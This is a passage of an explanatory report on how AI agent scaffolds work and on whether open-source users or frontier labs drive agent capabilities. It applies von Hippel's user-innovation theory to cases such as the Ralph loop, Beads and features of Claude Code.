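# Do open communities or frontier labs set the pace of AI agent capabilities?

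## What a scaffold is, and three meanings of "setting the pace"

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a piece of software. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so other software has to send it the task, carry out the actions specified in its output and return the results. Developers call that software a scaffold or, increasingly since early 2026, a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, had used a looser definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."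 Here, "scaffold" means everything around the model, whichever term an author uses.

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Writing a scaffold takes far less work. One widely used scaffold is about a hundred lines long, and thousands of people outside the labs have contributed code to scaffolds. They can change what an agent does without changing the model inside it, so it is an open question whether the labs or the people who build around their models set the pace of agent capabilities. The answer matters for safety testing and for law, because a test before release can cover only the scaffolds that the testers have at the time.

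### One task through the loop

Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, shows how the agent handles the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" from start to finish. The file auth.ts contains program code, and the tests are short programs that check whether that code works as intended.

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt: the instruction, some standing directions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and gets three failures.
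2. The scaffold sends the model everything so far, with the test output added at the end. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file of tests, and the scaffold supplies the contents of both.
3. The model asks for a change to auth.ts and then for another test run. The scaffold makes the change and runs the tests, and all three pass.
4. The model replies in plain text that it has fixed the fault. This reply contains no tool request, so the scaffold ends the loop and shows the message to the user.

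OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the scaffold appends each tool result to the earlier prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one request. The prompt therefore keeps growing, but every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When a conversation nears that limit, both Codex and Claude Code replace the older part with a shorter version, and instructions from early in the session may be lost.

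The scaffold also limits how long the model can work. Claude Code users can cap the number of turns or the money spent. With a cap of two turns, the run above would have stopped before the edit, and the same model would have failed a task it can do.

### The parts, and how small they can be

Barbaste and colleagues divide a scaffold into seven parts. The table compares each part of mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold from researchers at Princeton and Stanford, with a more elaborate version from a larger system. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent, and Gemini CLI is a coding agent from Google.

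| Part | What it does | In mini-SWE-agent | In a larger scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Alternates model calls with actions and decides when to stop | One simple loop | OpenHands: a saved log of every event, with some actions in parallel |
| Model connection | Builds the prompt and sends it to the model | One call, one template | Gemini CLI: choice among models during a run |
| Tools | Carry out what the model asks for | A command line only | Claude Code: 43 separate tools |
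| Memory and context | Manages what the model sees and keeps | The whole history, untrimmed | Codex: notes that carry over between sessions |
| Permissions | Allows, blocks or asks about an action | Limits on cost and steps | Codex: written rules, a model that reviews requests, and an isolated environment |
| Sub-agents | Hand part of a task to another agent | None | Claude Code: agents that start further agents |
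| Extensions | Let users add abilities | Replaceable Python components | Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

Even scaffolds for the same job differ widely in design. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that the number of tools the model could call ranged from 0 to 37. Aider gives the model no tools, and the user navigates the codebase instead.

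The mini-SWE-agent column is close to a complete description of that program. As *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes, the program starts a list of messages with the standing instructions and the task, sends the list to the model, picks a command out of the reply, runs it, adds the output to the list and repeats. According to the *mini-swe-agent* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the agent itself takes about 100 lines and works with any model, because it needs only text from the model. No session persists from one command to the next.

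This little program does well on a standard test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and SWE-bench dates mini-SWE-agent's first result, 65%, to July 2025. The program later reached 74% with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. SWE-bench now runs every model inside mini-SWE-agent for its default ranking, so that differences in score come from the models. (Evaluators also call the software that administers such a test a harness. That kind wraps a whole agent in order to grade it.)

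### Scaffolds, frameworks and plugins

People outside the labs publish several kinds of agent software, and only some are scaffolds. An agent framework, such as LangChain, is a library that a developer imports to build a scaffold. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish the two by how developers use them, building with a framework and working inside a scaffold. The distinction has blurred in 2026, as LangChain's makers now ship their own scaffold, Deep Agents, and Anthropic offers Claude Code's loop as a package that developers can import into other programs.

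A plugin or skill adds to an existing scaffold. It may contain written instructions, scripts, or a connection to an outside service, often through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking models to tools and data. A context file is simpler still. It is a text file, with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which a project's developers describe the project for the agent.

*Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional layer on top of all this, made up of programs that start an agent, check its work and start it again, either on a schedule or after an event such as a failed test. These programs issue the request that a person typed in the example above.

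### Who the community is

"The community" is a loose name for the people outside the frontier labs who publish scaffolds and workflows. Some are individuals, such as Paul Gauthier, who started Aider. Others are academics, as with mini-SWE-agent, or start-ups, such as LangChain. Databricks and Microsoft also publish agent software, but the name fits such large companies badly, although Databricks at least is not one of the labs whose models its software runs.

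*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of contributors, using the public records of 15 open-source agent frameworks on GitHub, where most such code appears. It found 12,594 people who had submitted code, after removing automated accounts. The median account was 8.3 years old, so these are mostly experienced programmers. The share of contributors who named a company in their profile averaged 38.8% across the 15 projects, ranging from 26.4% for AgentScope to 52.5% for Microsoft's Agent Framework.

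Those shares are weak evidence of who is paid for the work. Someone who leaves the company field empty may still be paid, and a professional developer may write agent code in their spare time. The sample also over-represents projects that survived, and it includes frameworks that OpenAI and Google run.

A short chronology, with dates mainly from Zhang and colleagues and from Lulla and colleagues, gives the order in which the main kinds of software appeared:

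- October 2022: LangChain opens its public code repository, a month before the launch of ChatGPT.
- March 2023: Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent that runs a language model in a loop, appears on GitHub.
- March and April 2025: OpenAI and Google open repositories for their own agent frameworks, and OpenAI launches the Codex command-line agent.
- July 2025: the developer Geoffrey Huntley publishes the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which restarts a coding agent over and over.
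- March to May 2026: Claude Code and Codex gain built-in commands for repeated or goal-driven runs.
- June 2026: Databricks releases Omnigent, which puts the scaffolds of several makers, Claude Code and Codex among them, behind one interface.

### Three senses of the question

Dates like these show priority, meaning who did something first in public. Outsiders do well by this measure; LangChain's repository, for example, is more than two years older than OpenAI's framework. But public dates can miss earlier work inside labs, which may use a method for months before anyone outside hears of it.

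Coming first is weak evidence of how much a scaffold improves results. The scaffold gain measures this directly. If a model scores *a* in one scaffold and *b* in another on the same tasks, the gain is *b* − *a*. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 112 long programming tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. With a single run per task and no outer program to restart the agent, the model completed 15 tasks (13.39%) in Codex and 14 in Claude Code, a rival lab's scaffold. It completed only 5 (4.46%) in mini-SWE-agent, a hundred-line program that holds up well on shorter problems.

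Bolin, who leads the open-source side of Codex, gave the labs' view in an interview with Turing Post, saying that the model dominates the experience but the harness still leaves much room for innovation.

In a third sense, setting the pace means being able to speed up, delay or withdraw a capability. Google did this in June 2026, when it ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers but kept it for business customers with the right licence. The program's code was public, and Alibaba had already adapted it to run its own Qwen models, but a copy of the code did not restore Google's service to consumers.

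Huntley's technique shows how much the three answers can differ. In its simplest form, it is a one-line script that gives Claude Code a file of instructions, waits for the agent to finish, and then gives it the same file again, in an endless loop. Each run starts with an empty context window and continues the work from the files the previous run left on disk. This gets around the problem of the growing prompt described earlier.

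The outsider set the pace in the sense of being first. Huntley published in July 2025, and Claude Code's command for recurring runs followed eight months later, in March 2026. Lulla and colleagues say the vendors adopted the technique.

The labs' later versions scored higher than the Ralph loop when Li and colleagues also compared ways of keeping an agent at work on long tasks. The Ralph loop completed 7.84% of the tasks, Claude Code's goal mode 17.65%, Codex's goal mode 20.59%, and a Claude Code mode that spreads the work over many sub-agents 24.11%. Li and colleagues say these figures apply only to the configurations they ran. The runs probably did not all cover the same tasks either, since three of the four percentages do not match any whole number of tasks out of 112. The comparison also has no run without a loop, so it does not show how much Ralph adds to an agent working alone.

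Context files are a user habit whose effect has been measured more cleanly, and they may add little. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, traced CLAUDE.md to users who were already writing such files, according to the newsletter Product Tapas. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied what Claude Code and Codex received from these files over 17 real tasks and 288 runs, and found no measurable change in how often the agents got the answer right. Most failures came from writing the code, and knowing more about the project did not help with that. The study could only rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points, so a modest benefit remains possible. The files may also save time without raising scores. Lulla and colleagues cite one study that links them to shorter runs, and another that found no gain in success and over 20% higher cost.

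Anthropic mostly controls the Ralph loop. The published line calls Claude Code, so a price rise, a tighter usage limit or a withdrawal of service would affect every user of the loop at once, whatever Huntley did. A better Claude model would improve the loop just as quickly. A user can replace Claude Code with another agent, and if that agent runs on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no company could switch the loop off. That model's abilities would then limit what the loop can do.

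## What user-innovation theory predicts

Huntley's loop fits a pattern that researchers have studied since the 1970s, in which users improve a product before its maker does. Eric von Hippel of the MIT Sloan School of Management developed the main theory of why this happens. His theory's predictions about agents can be tested against dated records and source code, but much of his evidence comes from scientific instruments and sports equipment, which differ from agents in important ways.

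*Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) defines users as firms or individuals that expect to benefit from using a product, and manufacturers as those that expect to benefit from selling it. A company can be both. Boeing manufactures aircraft but uses machine tools, so a metal-forming machine it develops for its own factory is a user innovation.

### How much users innovate, and which users

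Von Hippel's early research, from 1976 and 1977, found that users had developed about 80% of the most important innovations in scientific instruments and most of the major innovations in semiconductor processing (Baldwin and von Hippel, 2011, *Modeling a Paradigm Shift*).

The 80% figure comes from a list of important innovations, which leaves out every modification that failed. The figure therefore cannot show how likely a user's idea is to succeed, or whether users succeed more often than manufacturers.

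Surveys that start with users avoid this problem. Von Hippel collects eight that asked people whether they had developed or modified a product for their own use, whatever became of it. The share who had done so ranged from 9.8% of people on the mailing lists of outdoor-equipment catalogues to 36% in a study of firms that install pipe hangers. (His table also lists 37.8% for extreme sports, but his text gives that number as the response rate and 32% as the share who innovated.) He warns that innovators are more likely to answer such surveys, and that most of the samples were people who cared a great deal about the product. Baldwin and von Hippel cite a representative survey in the United Kingdom in which a smaller share, 6.2% of the population (about 3 million people), had recently developed or modified a consumer product.

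These surveys show that user innovation is common, but not that users produce the important innovations. Von Hippel thinks most of the innovations counted were probably minor.

A small group of users, called lead users, does most of this work. The term comes from von Hippel's *Lead Users*, a 1986 paper about market research. Companies normally ask typical customers what they want. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) argues that these customers are badly placed to judge unfamiliar products, partly because people who have just used an object in a familiar way find it harder to think of a new use for it, as experiments show. A lead user has a need before most of the market does and expects to gain a lot from a solution. The first trait makes it likely that other people will later want what the lead user builds, and the second is a reason to build it.

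Urban and von Hippel (1986; journal version 1988) tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards. They surveyed 136 people who had attended a trade show on such software and whose firms used it. Because the market was moving towards denser boards, they asked how dense each firm's boards were. They also asked how satisfied the firm was with its software and whether it had built or modified that software itself. From the answers, they grouped the respondents statistically into 38 lead users, who made denser boards on average and were dissatisfied with their software, and 98 others. Among the lead users, 87% had built or modified their software, compared with 1% of the others.

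Part of that gap may come from the method. Having built one's own system was the best single indicator of membership in the lead-user group, and if that answer was used to form the groups, they were bound to differ on it. This problem doesn't affect the study's product comparison, in which users preferred a proposed product with the lead users' features to the best commercial one, even at twice the price.

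For coding agents, one such trend is towards longer tasks with less supervision. People who leave an agent running overnight reach the limit of its context window long before people who ask for small corrections, and they gain more from a workaround such as the Ralph loop.

A study of library software suggests that manufacturers often already know about the needs that lead users' innovations meet. Among 102 Australian libraries, 26% had modified their computerised catalogues well beyond the adjustments the makers allowed. Nine of them added internet search before their suppliers offered it. Managers at two suppliers judged that 25 of 39 modifications had at least medium commercial importance, and the suppliers later built many of the functions into their own products. But the managers also said that their firms had generally known about the need already, and had learned something new from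 the users' work in only 10–20% of cases. A manufacturer may know of a need for years before it expects enough sales to justify meeting it. So if a lab adds a feature months after users did, the dates alone don't prove that the lab got the idea from them.

### Sticky information

Users and manufacturers also tend to make different kinds of improvement. Von Hippel argues that this is because information is often "sticky", meaning hard to move from where it arises. Users know their needs and working conditions, while manufacturers know the technology they specialise in, so each group finds it easiest to innovate with what it already knows.

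One of his examples is a machine that used a camera to place components on circuit boards. It failed in a customer's factory because some of the boards there were yellow, and the camera could not pick out the metal pattern against yellow. The factory's staff knew that their boards varied in colour, but the samples they had given the developers happened to be green, and nobody had thought to mention the other colours. The staff could easily have passed this fact on, but the developers could not have known to ask for it among the thousands of other facts about the factory.

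The same difficulty arises with agents. An accountant who uses an agent to prepare monthly accounts knows which mistakes matter but could hardly list them all for a lab in advance. The lab knows how a model responds to changes in training, which the accountant has no way to find out.

Riggs and von Hippel looked for this division of labour in 64 innovations in two types of instrument for analysing the surface chemistry of solids (*Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation*, 1994). The table shows the share of each kind of improvement that came from users and from manufacturers.

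| Type of improvement | Users | Manufacturers | Innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New functional capability | 82% | 18% | 17 |
| Sensitivity, resolution or accuracy | 48% | 52% | 23 |
| Convenience or reliability | 13% | 87% | 24 |

Users were the first to adapt the instruments to image magnetic regions too small for a microscope to resolve, for example, while manufacturers were the first to computerise the adjustments. These percentages imply that users made about 28 of the 64 innovations, or 44%, far below the 80% in the earlier work. Users' share will be smaller in a sample that includes many improvements in convenience. Their share also varied over time and between types of instrument. Users tended to develop the scientifically important innovations, and manufacturers the commercially important ones.

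That last finding suggests a rival explanation: manufacturers may leave new functions to users because new functions earn less, with sticky information playing little part. Von Hippel acknowledges that the table cannot rule this out, and responds by citing a 1998 study by Ogawa. Ogawa examined 24 inventory-management innovations developed jointly by the equipment maker NEC and the convenience-store chain Seven-Eleven Japan, taking account of how much profit each side expected. The chain did more of the need-related design when information about the stores' needs was stickier (a correlation of 0.58), and less of the technical design when the technical information was stickier. This supports von Hippel's explanation, though all the evidence comes from one pair of firms with a close relationship.

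Manufacturers can respond by handing part of the design work to users. The encyclopedia entry *Eric von Hippel* describes "toolkits for user innovation" as coordinated sets of design tools that let users create new products in their own design language, testing and revising as they go. Coding agents' plugin and skill systems come close to this description. A user can write a skill in ordinary English, run it at once and correct it without the lab having to learn what the user needs.

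### Why users give their work away

Von Hippel calls it "free revealing" when an innovator voluntarily gives up exclusive rights to an innovation and lets everyone have the information. The practice is much older than open-source software. In 1812 the engineer Richard Trevithick developed a new high-pressure steam engine and let anyone use the design without charge. The engine was soon widely used to pump water out of Cornish mines. Other engineers improved it and published their changes in a monthly journal that a group of mine managers had founded to spread good practice among competing mines.

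Innovators can benefit from giving a design away. Other people may improve it, the innovator may gain a reputation, and a supplier may start making the product more cheaply than the innovator could. Keeping a design secret or enforcing a patent also costs money. For a developer who creates an agent workflow, the supplier is often a lab. Once the lab builds the workflow into its product, the developer no longer has to maintain it.

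Rivalry weakens these incentives. Baldwin and von Hippel cite research on companies that sell devices running Linux, the open-source operating system. These companies split their code into modules, cooperating on the open ones and competing on the closed ones. Start-ups that sell agents have similar reasons to publish one part of a scaffold and withhold another.

### Who can afford to innovate

Baldwin and von Hippel turn these ideas into a model of costs. They begin with a design, meaning the instructions for making a new product or service. With software, the design is nearly the same thing as the product. Creating it has a design cost, *d*. Passing information about it between organisations, or telling customers about it, has a communication cost, *c*. The value *v* is what the design is worth to a participant after subtracting the costs of production and of any patents, secrecy or contracts.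 An innovation is viable if *v* is greater than *d* + *c* for every participant it needs. This condition takes a different form for each way of organising the work:

- A single user does not have to communicate with other organisations. The innovation is viable if *d* is less than its value to that one user.
- A producer can spread the cost over many customers. If it sells *Q* copies at a price *p*, again after production and transaction costs, it needs *p* × *Q* to exceed *d* + *c*.
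- In an open collaboration, people share the work and publish the results. Each contributor must expect to receive more value from the others than it costs to communicate with them. In addition, the total design cost must be less than the combined value that the contributors place on their own parts. With *N* contributors, this limit is *N* times as high as the limit for an average single user.

Some invented numbers show how the conditions apply to agents. Suppose that a developer's time costs $100 an hour.

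| | Context file | Full scaffold | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design cost | $200 | $200,000 | $1 billion |
| Value to one developer | $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| One developer working alone | Viable | Not viable | Not viable |
| Open collaboration | Not needed | Viable with 100 contributors | Over 333,000 contributors |
| Producer | Not viable | Viable | Viable |

The context file takes two hours to write and saves five hours of repeated explanation. A company could hardly sell such a file, because the developer would pay no more than the $200 it costs to write one, and few other projects could use it.

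The full scaffold takes 2,000 hours to build, far more work than it is worth to any one developer. Suppose that 100 developers each write a part that costs $2,000 and is worth $3,000 to its author. The total cost of $200,000 is below the combined value of $300,000, so the project is within the group's limit. The rest of the scaffold is worth another $2,000 to each developer. If each expects the others to deliver half of it, the expected gain from sharing is $1,000 each. That gain would justify five hours of discussion and code review ($500), but not 15 hours ($1,500). Whether the project starts therefore depends on how much time communication takes.

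A producer that built the same scaffold and sold it to 20,000 customers at $50 each would take in $1 million, enough to cover the design and $300,000 of marketing. In this region of the model, open projects and producers compete, much as OpenHands and Claude Code do.

The result changes if the user is a large company or the scaffold is very simple. A company whose 1,000 developers each value the scaffold at $5,000 could spend up to $5 million to build its own. A very small scaffold can be worth building for just one developer. If a program like mini-SWE-agent took 40 hours to write, it would cost $4,000, less than the $5,000 it is worth to that developer.

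At $3,000 of value per contributor, a collaboration would need more than 333,000 people to cover the cost of the training run. The work would also have to divide into modules that one person or a few people could complete independently, but training adjusts a model's parameters together. A producer with 10 million customers paying $200 each would take in $2 billion and could cover the cost. Some producers then publish the trained model with open weights, so outsiders can use and modify it without paying for the training run.

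The model shows who could afford an innovation, but not who will make it first or whose version will work better. Predictions about who will be first have to come from the concepts of lead users and sticky information.

### Predictions for agents

Applied to agents, the theory gives five predictions:

1. Users should be first in public with most functions that let agents do something new, and labs should make most of the improvements in reliability and convenience. The instrument study's shares of 82% and 87% give a rough benchmark. A dated record in which labs introduced most of the new functions would count against the theory.
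2. Labs should be first with anything that requires training a frontier model. Users might describe the need earlier or imitate the ability with prompts, but they could not afford the trained version.
3. Users should publish scaffolds, prompts and skills quickly and free of charge. People who compete with one another or plan to sell the software should hold more back.
4. A small share of users, those whose work presses hardest on the limits of current agents, should produce most of the designs that others adopt.
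5. Labs should build useful designs from users into their own products, though not designs such as jailbreaks, which they are trying to prevent. Evidence of copying has to include more than dates, for the reason that the library study gives.

### Users inside the labs

The first prediction is about users, who are not the same group as the outsiders this report compares with the labs. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI write software with their own companies' coding agents, so when they improve an agent to do their own work, they innovate as users, just as Boeing does when it improves its machine tools. A start-up that sells a scaffold is a producer, even though it is outside the labs. If a lab engineer invents a new way of running agents to get through a large programming job, the prediction is correct, but outsiders have not set the pace.

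The makers of scientific instruments had less of this experience, since they could build a microscope without studying magnetic materials all day. People who build coding agents do the same kind of work as many of their customers, and they can try a new model before its release. A lab that hosts its agent can also study how customers use it, within its privacy terms, whereas the developers of the circuit-board machine had only a few green samples.

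Outsiders should still have an advantage in work that the AI labs' staff rarely do. In a survey of 291 mountain bikers, 19% had built or modified equipment. Of these innovators, 84.5% strongly agreed that they knew of the need from frequent personal experience, and most used technical knowledge they already had. One reported that his pedals spun when he took his feet off them in mid-air, a problem only a rider who could do such tricks would meet. Von Hippel calls the narrow areas where users have this experience and knowledge "low-cost innovation niches." This refines the first prediction, since outsiders' lead over the labs should be small in ordinary programming and larger in fields such as accounting, law or laboratory work, where the AI labs' staff have less experience.

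### Dependence on the labs' models

Von Hippel (2002), in *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks*, argues that user networks can function entirely without manufacturers under certain conditions. For example, some users must have enough reason to innovate, and some must have a reason to reveal their work. People who build scaffolds meet both conditions, but they still depend on manufacturers because their programs do nothing without a model.

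Baldwin and von Hippel describe hybrids of this sort. Intel designs complex processors, and companies, individual users and open projects write software for them. Game companies build the engines on which players create modifications. The comparison with Intel is imperfect because a lab keeps control of a model it hosts, whereas a processor stays with its buyer, as an open-weight model does.

In the cost model, the price of running an AI model is a production cost, and for a hosted model the lab sets that price. Suppose an overnight loop saves a developer five hours, worth $500, and uses $300 of model calls, for a gain of $200. If the lab doubles its price, the calls cost $600 and the loop loses $100, even if writing it cost nothing. The loop is almost free to copy, as the theory assumes for software, but each run costs money.

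The quality of the model matters as much as its price. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, find that open-source projects such as Auto-GPT and Aider put chat models in loops with access to files within months of GPT-4's release in 2023. Models could not yet make good use of these loops. The best model of that time solved 1.96% of the problems on SWE-bench. By May 2025 the best result was above 70%, though on a version of the test that people had checked for quality, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Outsiders built the function early, consistent with the first prediction, but it became useful for this kind of work only after the labs had trained better models, so outsiders did not control the timing.

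### Cheaper design for both sides

Coding agents can also lower the design costs in the model by helping people write scaffolds, so individuals and small groups can take on more projects. If agents cut the cost of the full scaffold in the earlier example from $200,000 to $4,000, one developer could justify building it alone.

Quispe and Xu provide some evidence that agents widen what individuals can do. They followed 5,346 GitHub developers over 28 months and dated each person's adoption of Claude Code by the first code contribution that listed it as a co-author. Developers worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages before adoption, and this number rose by 2.5 in the month of adoption. About two-thirds of the increase remained when the researchers excluded contributions that listed Claude as a co-author. Developers who had used few languages took up the most new ones.

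The study does not establish that Claude Code caused the change, and Quispe and Xu describe their results as associations. People may install an agent because they have already decided to write a program in an unfamiliar language. The study also measured the languages in which people delivered code, not what they could write unaided, but delivery is what matters for the theory. A user who knows the need but lacks the programming knowledge can now get some of that knowledge from the agent, so technical information is less sticky than it was.

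Labs have the same tools as users, and usually have new models before anyone else. An agent that helps a user write a scaffold in a weekend can help a lab reproduce it the following week. The user-innovation model therefore predicts more total innovation by users, but not a longer lead over the labs. If labs copy faster than users invent, users could be first more often than before but hold each lead for less time.

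## Workflows that moved between users and labs

In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added to their products several workflows that users had already developed, sometimes within months. These cases are unusually well documented because users blogged about their methods while still working them out, and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has explained in interviews where many of its features came from. Other capabilities started in a lab and spread from there, and a few appeared in several places at about the same time.

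### The Ralph loop

Geoffrey Huntley writes in *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* that he discovered his loop, which repeatedly restarts a coding agent, in February 2025, while using language models to copy the features of existing software. He first demonstrated it to about 15 people at a meetup in San Francisco. He remembers the meetup as being in July, but *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) dates it to 19 June. Dex Horthy, who wrote that account, runs the software company HumanLayer and was at the meetup. Huntley published a blog post about the loop in July, and Anthropic released its plugin in December, ten months after the discovery, six after the meetup and five after the post.

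The line of code in the July post, as Dex reproduces it, started Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Later versions start Claude Code, and any agent that runs from a command line will work. In *Why the Anthropic Ralph plugin sucks (use a bash loop instead)*, Pocock describes a typical set-up. Each new agent receives the fixed instructions, a description of the finished product and a file of progress notes. It reads the notes and the existing code, picks one unfinished task, works on it and exits. The next agent then continues from the updated files.

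Dex tried this in August 2025 on a website whose code had become untidy. He spent half an hour with Claude writing a document of coding standards and another half hour improving it with an engineer who knew the field better. Then he ran an agent in a loop with the instruction to make the code match the standards. Over six hours the agent wrote a plan and worked through it. His colleagues mostly liked the result but never used it, because other people had changed the same files in the meantime. Dex now prefers to run the loop once a night and merge one small change each morning.

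The loop doesn't stop by itself when the work is done. Huntley told the meetup about "overbaking", in which an agent left running too long adds things nobody wanted, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. Users can prevent this by setting a test for completion that a program can check. *Unpacking the ‘unpossible’ AI coding logic of Ralph Wiggum* (Sawers, 2026) describes a developer who used a loop to move a project from one testing library to another. The run could end successfully only when all tests passed, the new library's settings file had replaced the old one, and no code still used the old library. It also had limits on passes, text and cost.

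Huntley concedes that the method is wasteful because every pass reloads the specifications. But he puts the running cost at $10.42 an hour, which he argues is cheap enough that the waste doesn't matter.

### Why users rejected the official plugin

Anthropic was open about where its plugin came from. The plugin's page, *Ralph Loop*, describes it as an implementation of "the Ralph Wiggum technique", and the instructions published with the code mention Huntley by name. The plugin had been in an internal Anthropic marketplace before its public release, so the company had taken up the idea somewhat earlier than December. By December 2026, the plugin had 196,527 installs.

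The plugin uses a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the model tries to finish. The user gives a task and a phrase, such as DONE, that marks completion. The hook blocks the exit and sends the original prompt again until the model's reply contains the phrase or the agent reaches a maximum number of passes.

All of this happens in one session, so the conversation keeps growing, whereas each pass in Huntley's version starts with an empty context window. Dex wrote that the purpose of Ralph had always been to "carve off small bits of work into independent context windows," not to run forever. He also found the plugin fragile. For example, deleting its tracking file at the wrong moment stopped Claude from working in that project until he disabled the plugin.

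Pocock illustrates the difference with invented figures. In a single session, the context window is about 20% full after the first pass, 35% after the second and 50% after the third. He believes models start to make worse decisions at about 40%. If each further pass added 15 points, the seventh would need 110% of the window, and Claude Code would have to replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Sawers quotes Huntley as calling this step, known as compaction, "the devil."

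Pocock's argument for the 40% threshold is weak because he gives no measurements. He reasons that the number of relationships between pieces of text grows with the square of the length. This is true of the computation in standard models, but it doesn't show that a model's decisions get worse at any particular point. The objection to summaries is stronger, although the plugin does send the original prompt again on each pass. A summary can still lose details from the specifications and the reasons for earlier choices, unless the agent reads them again.

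Press coverage confused the two designs. VentureBeat reported that Huntley's loop fed the model's entire output, errors included, into the next pass. The published line of code can't do that, because it sends the model only the contents of the instruction file. An agent learns of an earlier failure only if the failure left a trace on disk or the agent runs into the same problem.

The labs' next versions still ran in a single session. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex, which Willison (2026) called "their own version of the Ralph loop." The user sets a goal, and Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. It does this mainly by adding a standard prompt at the end of each turn. Claude Code got its own /goal command on 11 May, according to the software firm Inventive HQ. Anthropic explains that a model checks after each turn whether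 the user's condition holds, and if it doesn't, Claude starts another turn. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes Anthropic's reason for this design, which is to keep Claude from deciding for itself what is "good enough" and stopping too early.

Both commands therefore continue one conversation, as the plugin did. Yet in the comparison by Li and colleagues, the two goal modes each completed more than twice the share of long tasks that the Ralph loop did. The scaffolds also differed in other ways, so fresh context may still help. But the result makes it hard to argue that running a loop in a single session defeats the purpose.

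The short gap between the two goal commands is also weak evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI. Eleven days is very little time to design, build and test a feature, so Anthropic had probably started on its command before OpenAI released one. Both labs could have been responding to the popularity of Ralph, or to their own users' long tasks. Anthropic's plugin is good evidence that Huntley influenced Anthropic, but the evidence that he influenced OpenAI is a resemblance that Willison noticed.

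### Beads and the agent's to-do list

Steve Yegge had a different problem with memory while building a large system to coordinate coding agents. His agents kept their plans in text files, and by the time he abandoned the project, they had accumulated 605 obsolete plans. *Introducing Beads* (Yegge, 2025) presented what he had saved from it, a small issue tracker for agents. The tracker has been open source since 12 October 2025, according to the software directory entry *Beads*.

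Beads stores tasks and the links between them as structured records alongside the project's code. Suppose an agent is adding a phone number to a customer form. It records one task for the database and another for the form, and marks the second as blocked by the first. While working on the database, it finds an unrelated fault and records that as a third task, discovered during the first. If the session ends there, a new agent can query Beads for the tasks that are ready to start. With ordinary text files, it would have to read all the old plans and guess which ones still applied.

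Claude Code gained a feature called Tasks three months later, in January 2026. Yegge says that Beads inspired it, and that Anthropic credited him in a blog post but soon took the post down. This is only Yegge's account, and the deleted post is hard to interpret as evidence because Anthropic may have removed it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

Anthropic had known about the general need for some time. Claude Code already had a to-do list, TodoWrite, which Yegge criticised in his essay as broken and which Tasks later replaced. Similarly, suppliers of the library catalogues that von Hippel studied had usually heard of a need before users showed them a solution. If Yegge's account is right, Beads contributed a better design for a function that Anthropic already offered.

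### Habits that became features of Claude Code

Cherny looks for what he calls latent demand, meaning things people already do with a product that it wasn't designed for. *Head of Claude Code*, from Lenny's Newsletter, lists this idea among the influences on both Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for people who don't program. Cherny, who once worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, takes Facebook as his model. According to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a set of notes on his views, Facebook started Marketplace after finding that 40% of posts in its groups were about buying and selling.

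Plan mode is the simplest example. Cherny noticed that users were asking Claude to think through an idea without writing any code yet. Some wanted a conversation and others a detailed specification. One Sunday night, he read complaints and requests on public GitHub pages and in Anthropic's internal feedback channel, then wrote the feature in about half an hour. It was released the next morning. By his account, it only added a sentence to the prompt asking the model not to code.

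Chiang independently confirms the habit in *The Man Who Built Claude Code Was Changed By It*, recalling having written the same request into prompts in the first quarter of 2025. Many people probably thought of it separately, so nobody can sensibly name a single inventor. Anthropic made it unnecessary for users to type the request themselves.

The CLAUDE.md file has a similar history, except that the users were inside the lab. In late 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code to the public, Cherny saw Anthropic engineers writing notes for themselves and having the model read them. Outsiders had a comparable practice in 2024, when Cursor, a start-up's code editor, already read a project's rules from a file. The case supports the theory that users find new functions first, but it gives little support to the claim that outsiders set the pace.

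Cowork grew out of uses that Anthropic hadn't planned for. According to the notes on Cherny's views, people used Claude Code to grow tomatoes, analyse genomes, recover damaged wedding photographs and interpret MRI scans. One data scientist learned to open a terminal just to run database queries with it, and within a week the whole team was doing the same. *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made Cowork after users pointed out that Claude Code was really a general-purpose agent. The team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code, and launched it in January 2026.

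Users discovered that an existing scaffold was useful for more than programming, and Anthropic took ten days to build a version that was easier to use. That speed is relevant to the worry that labs can copy faster than users invent, because it leaves outsiders very little time to turn the same discovery into a business.

### OpenClaw

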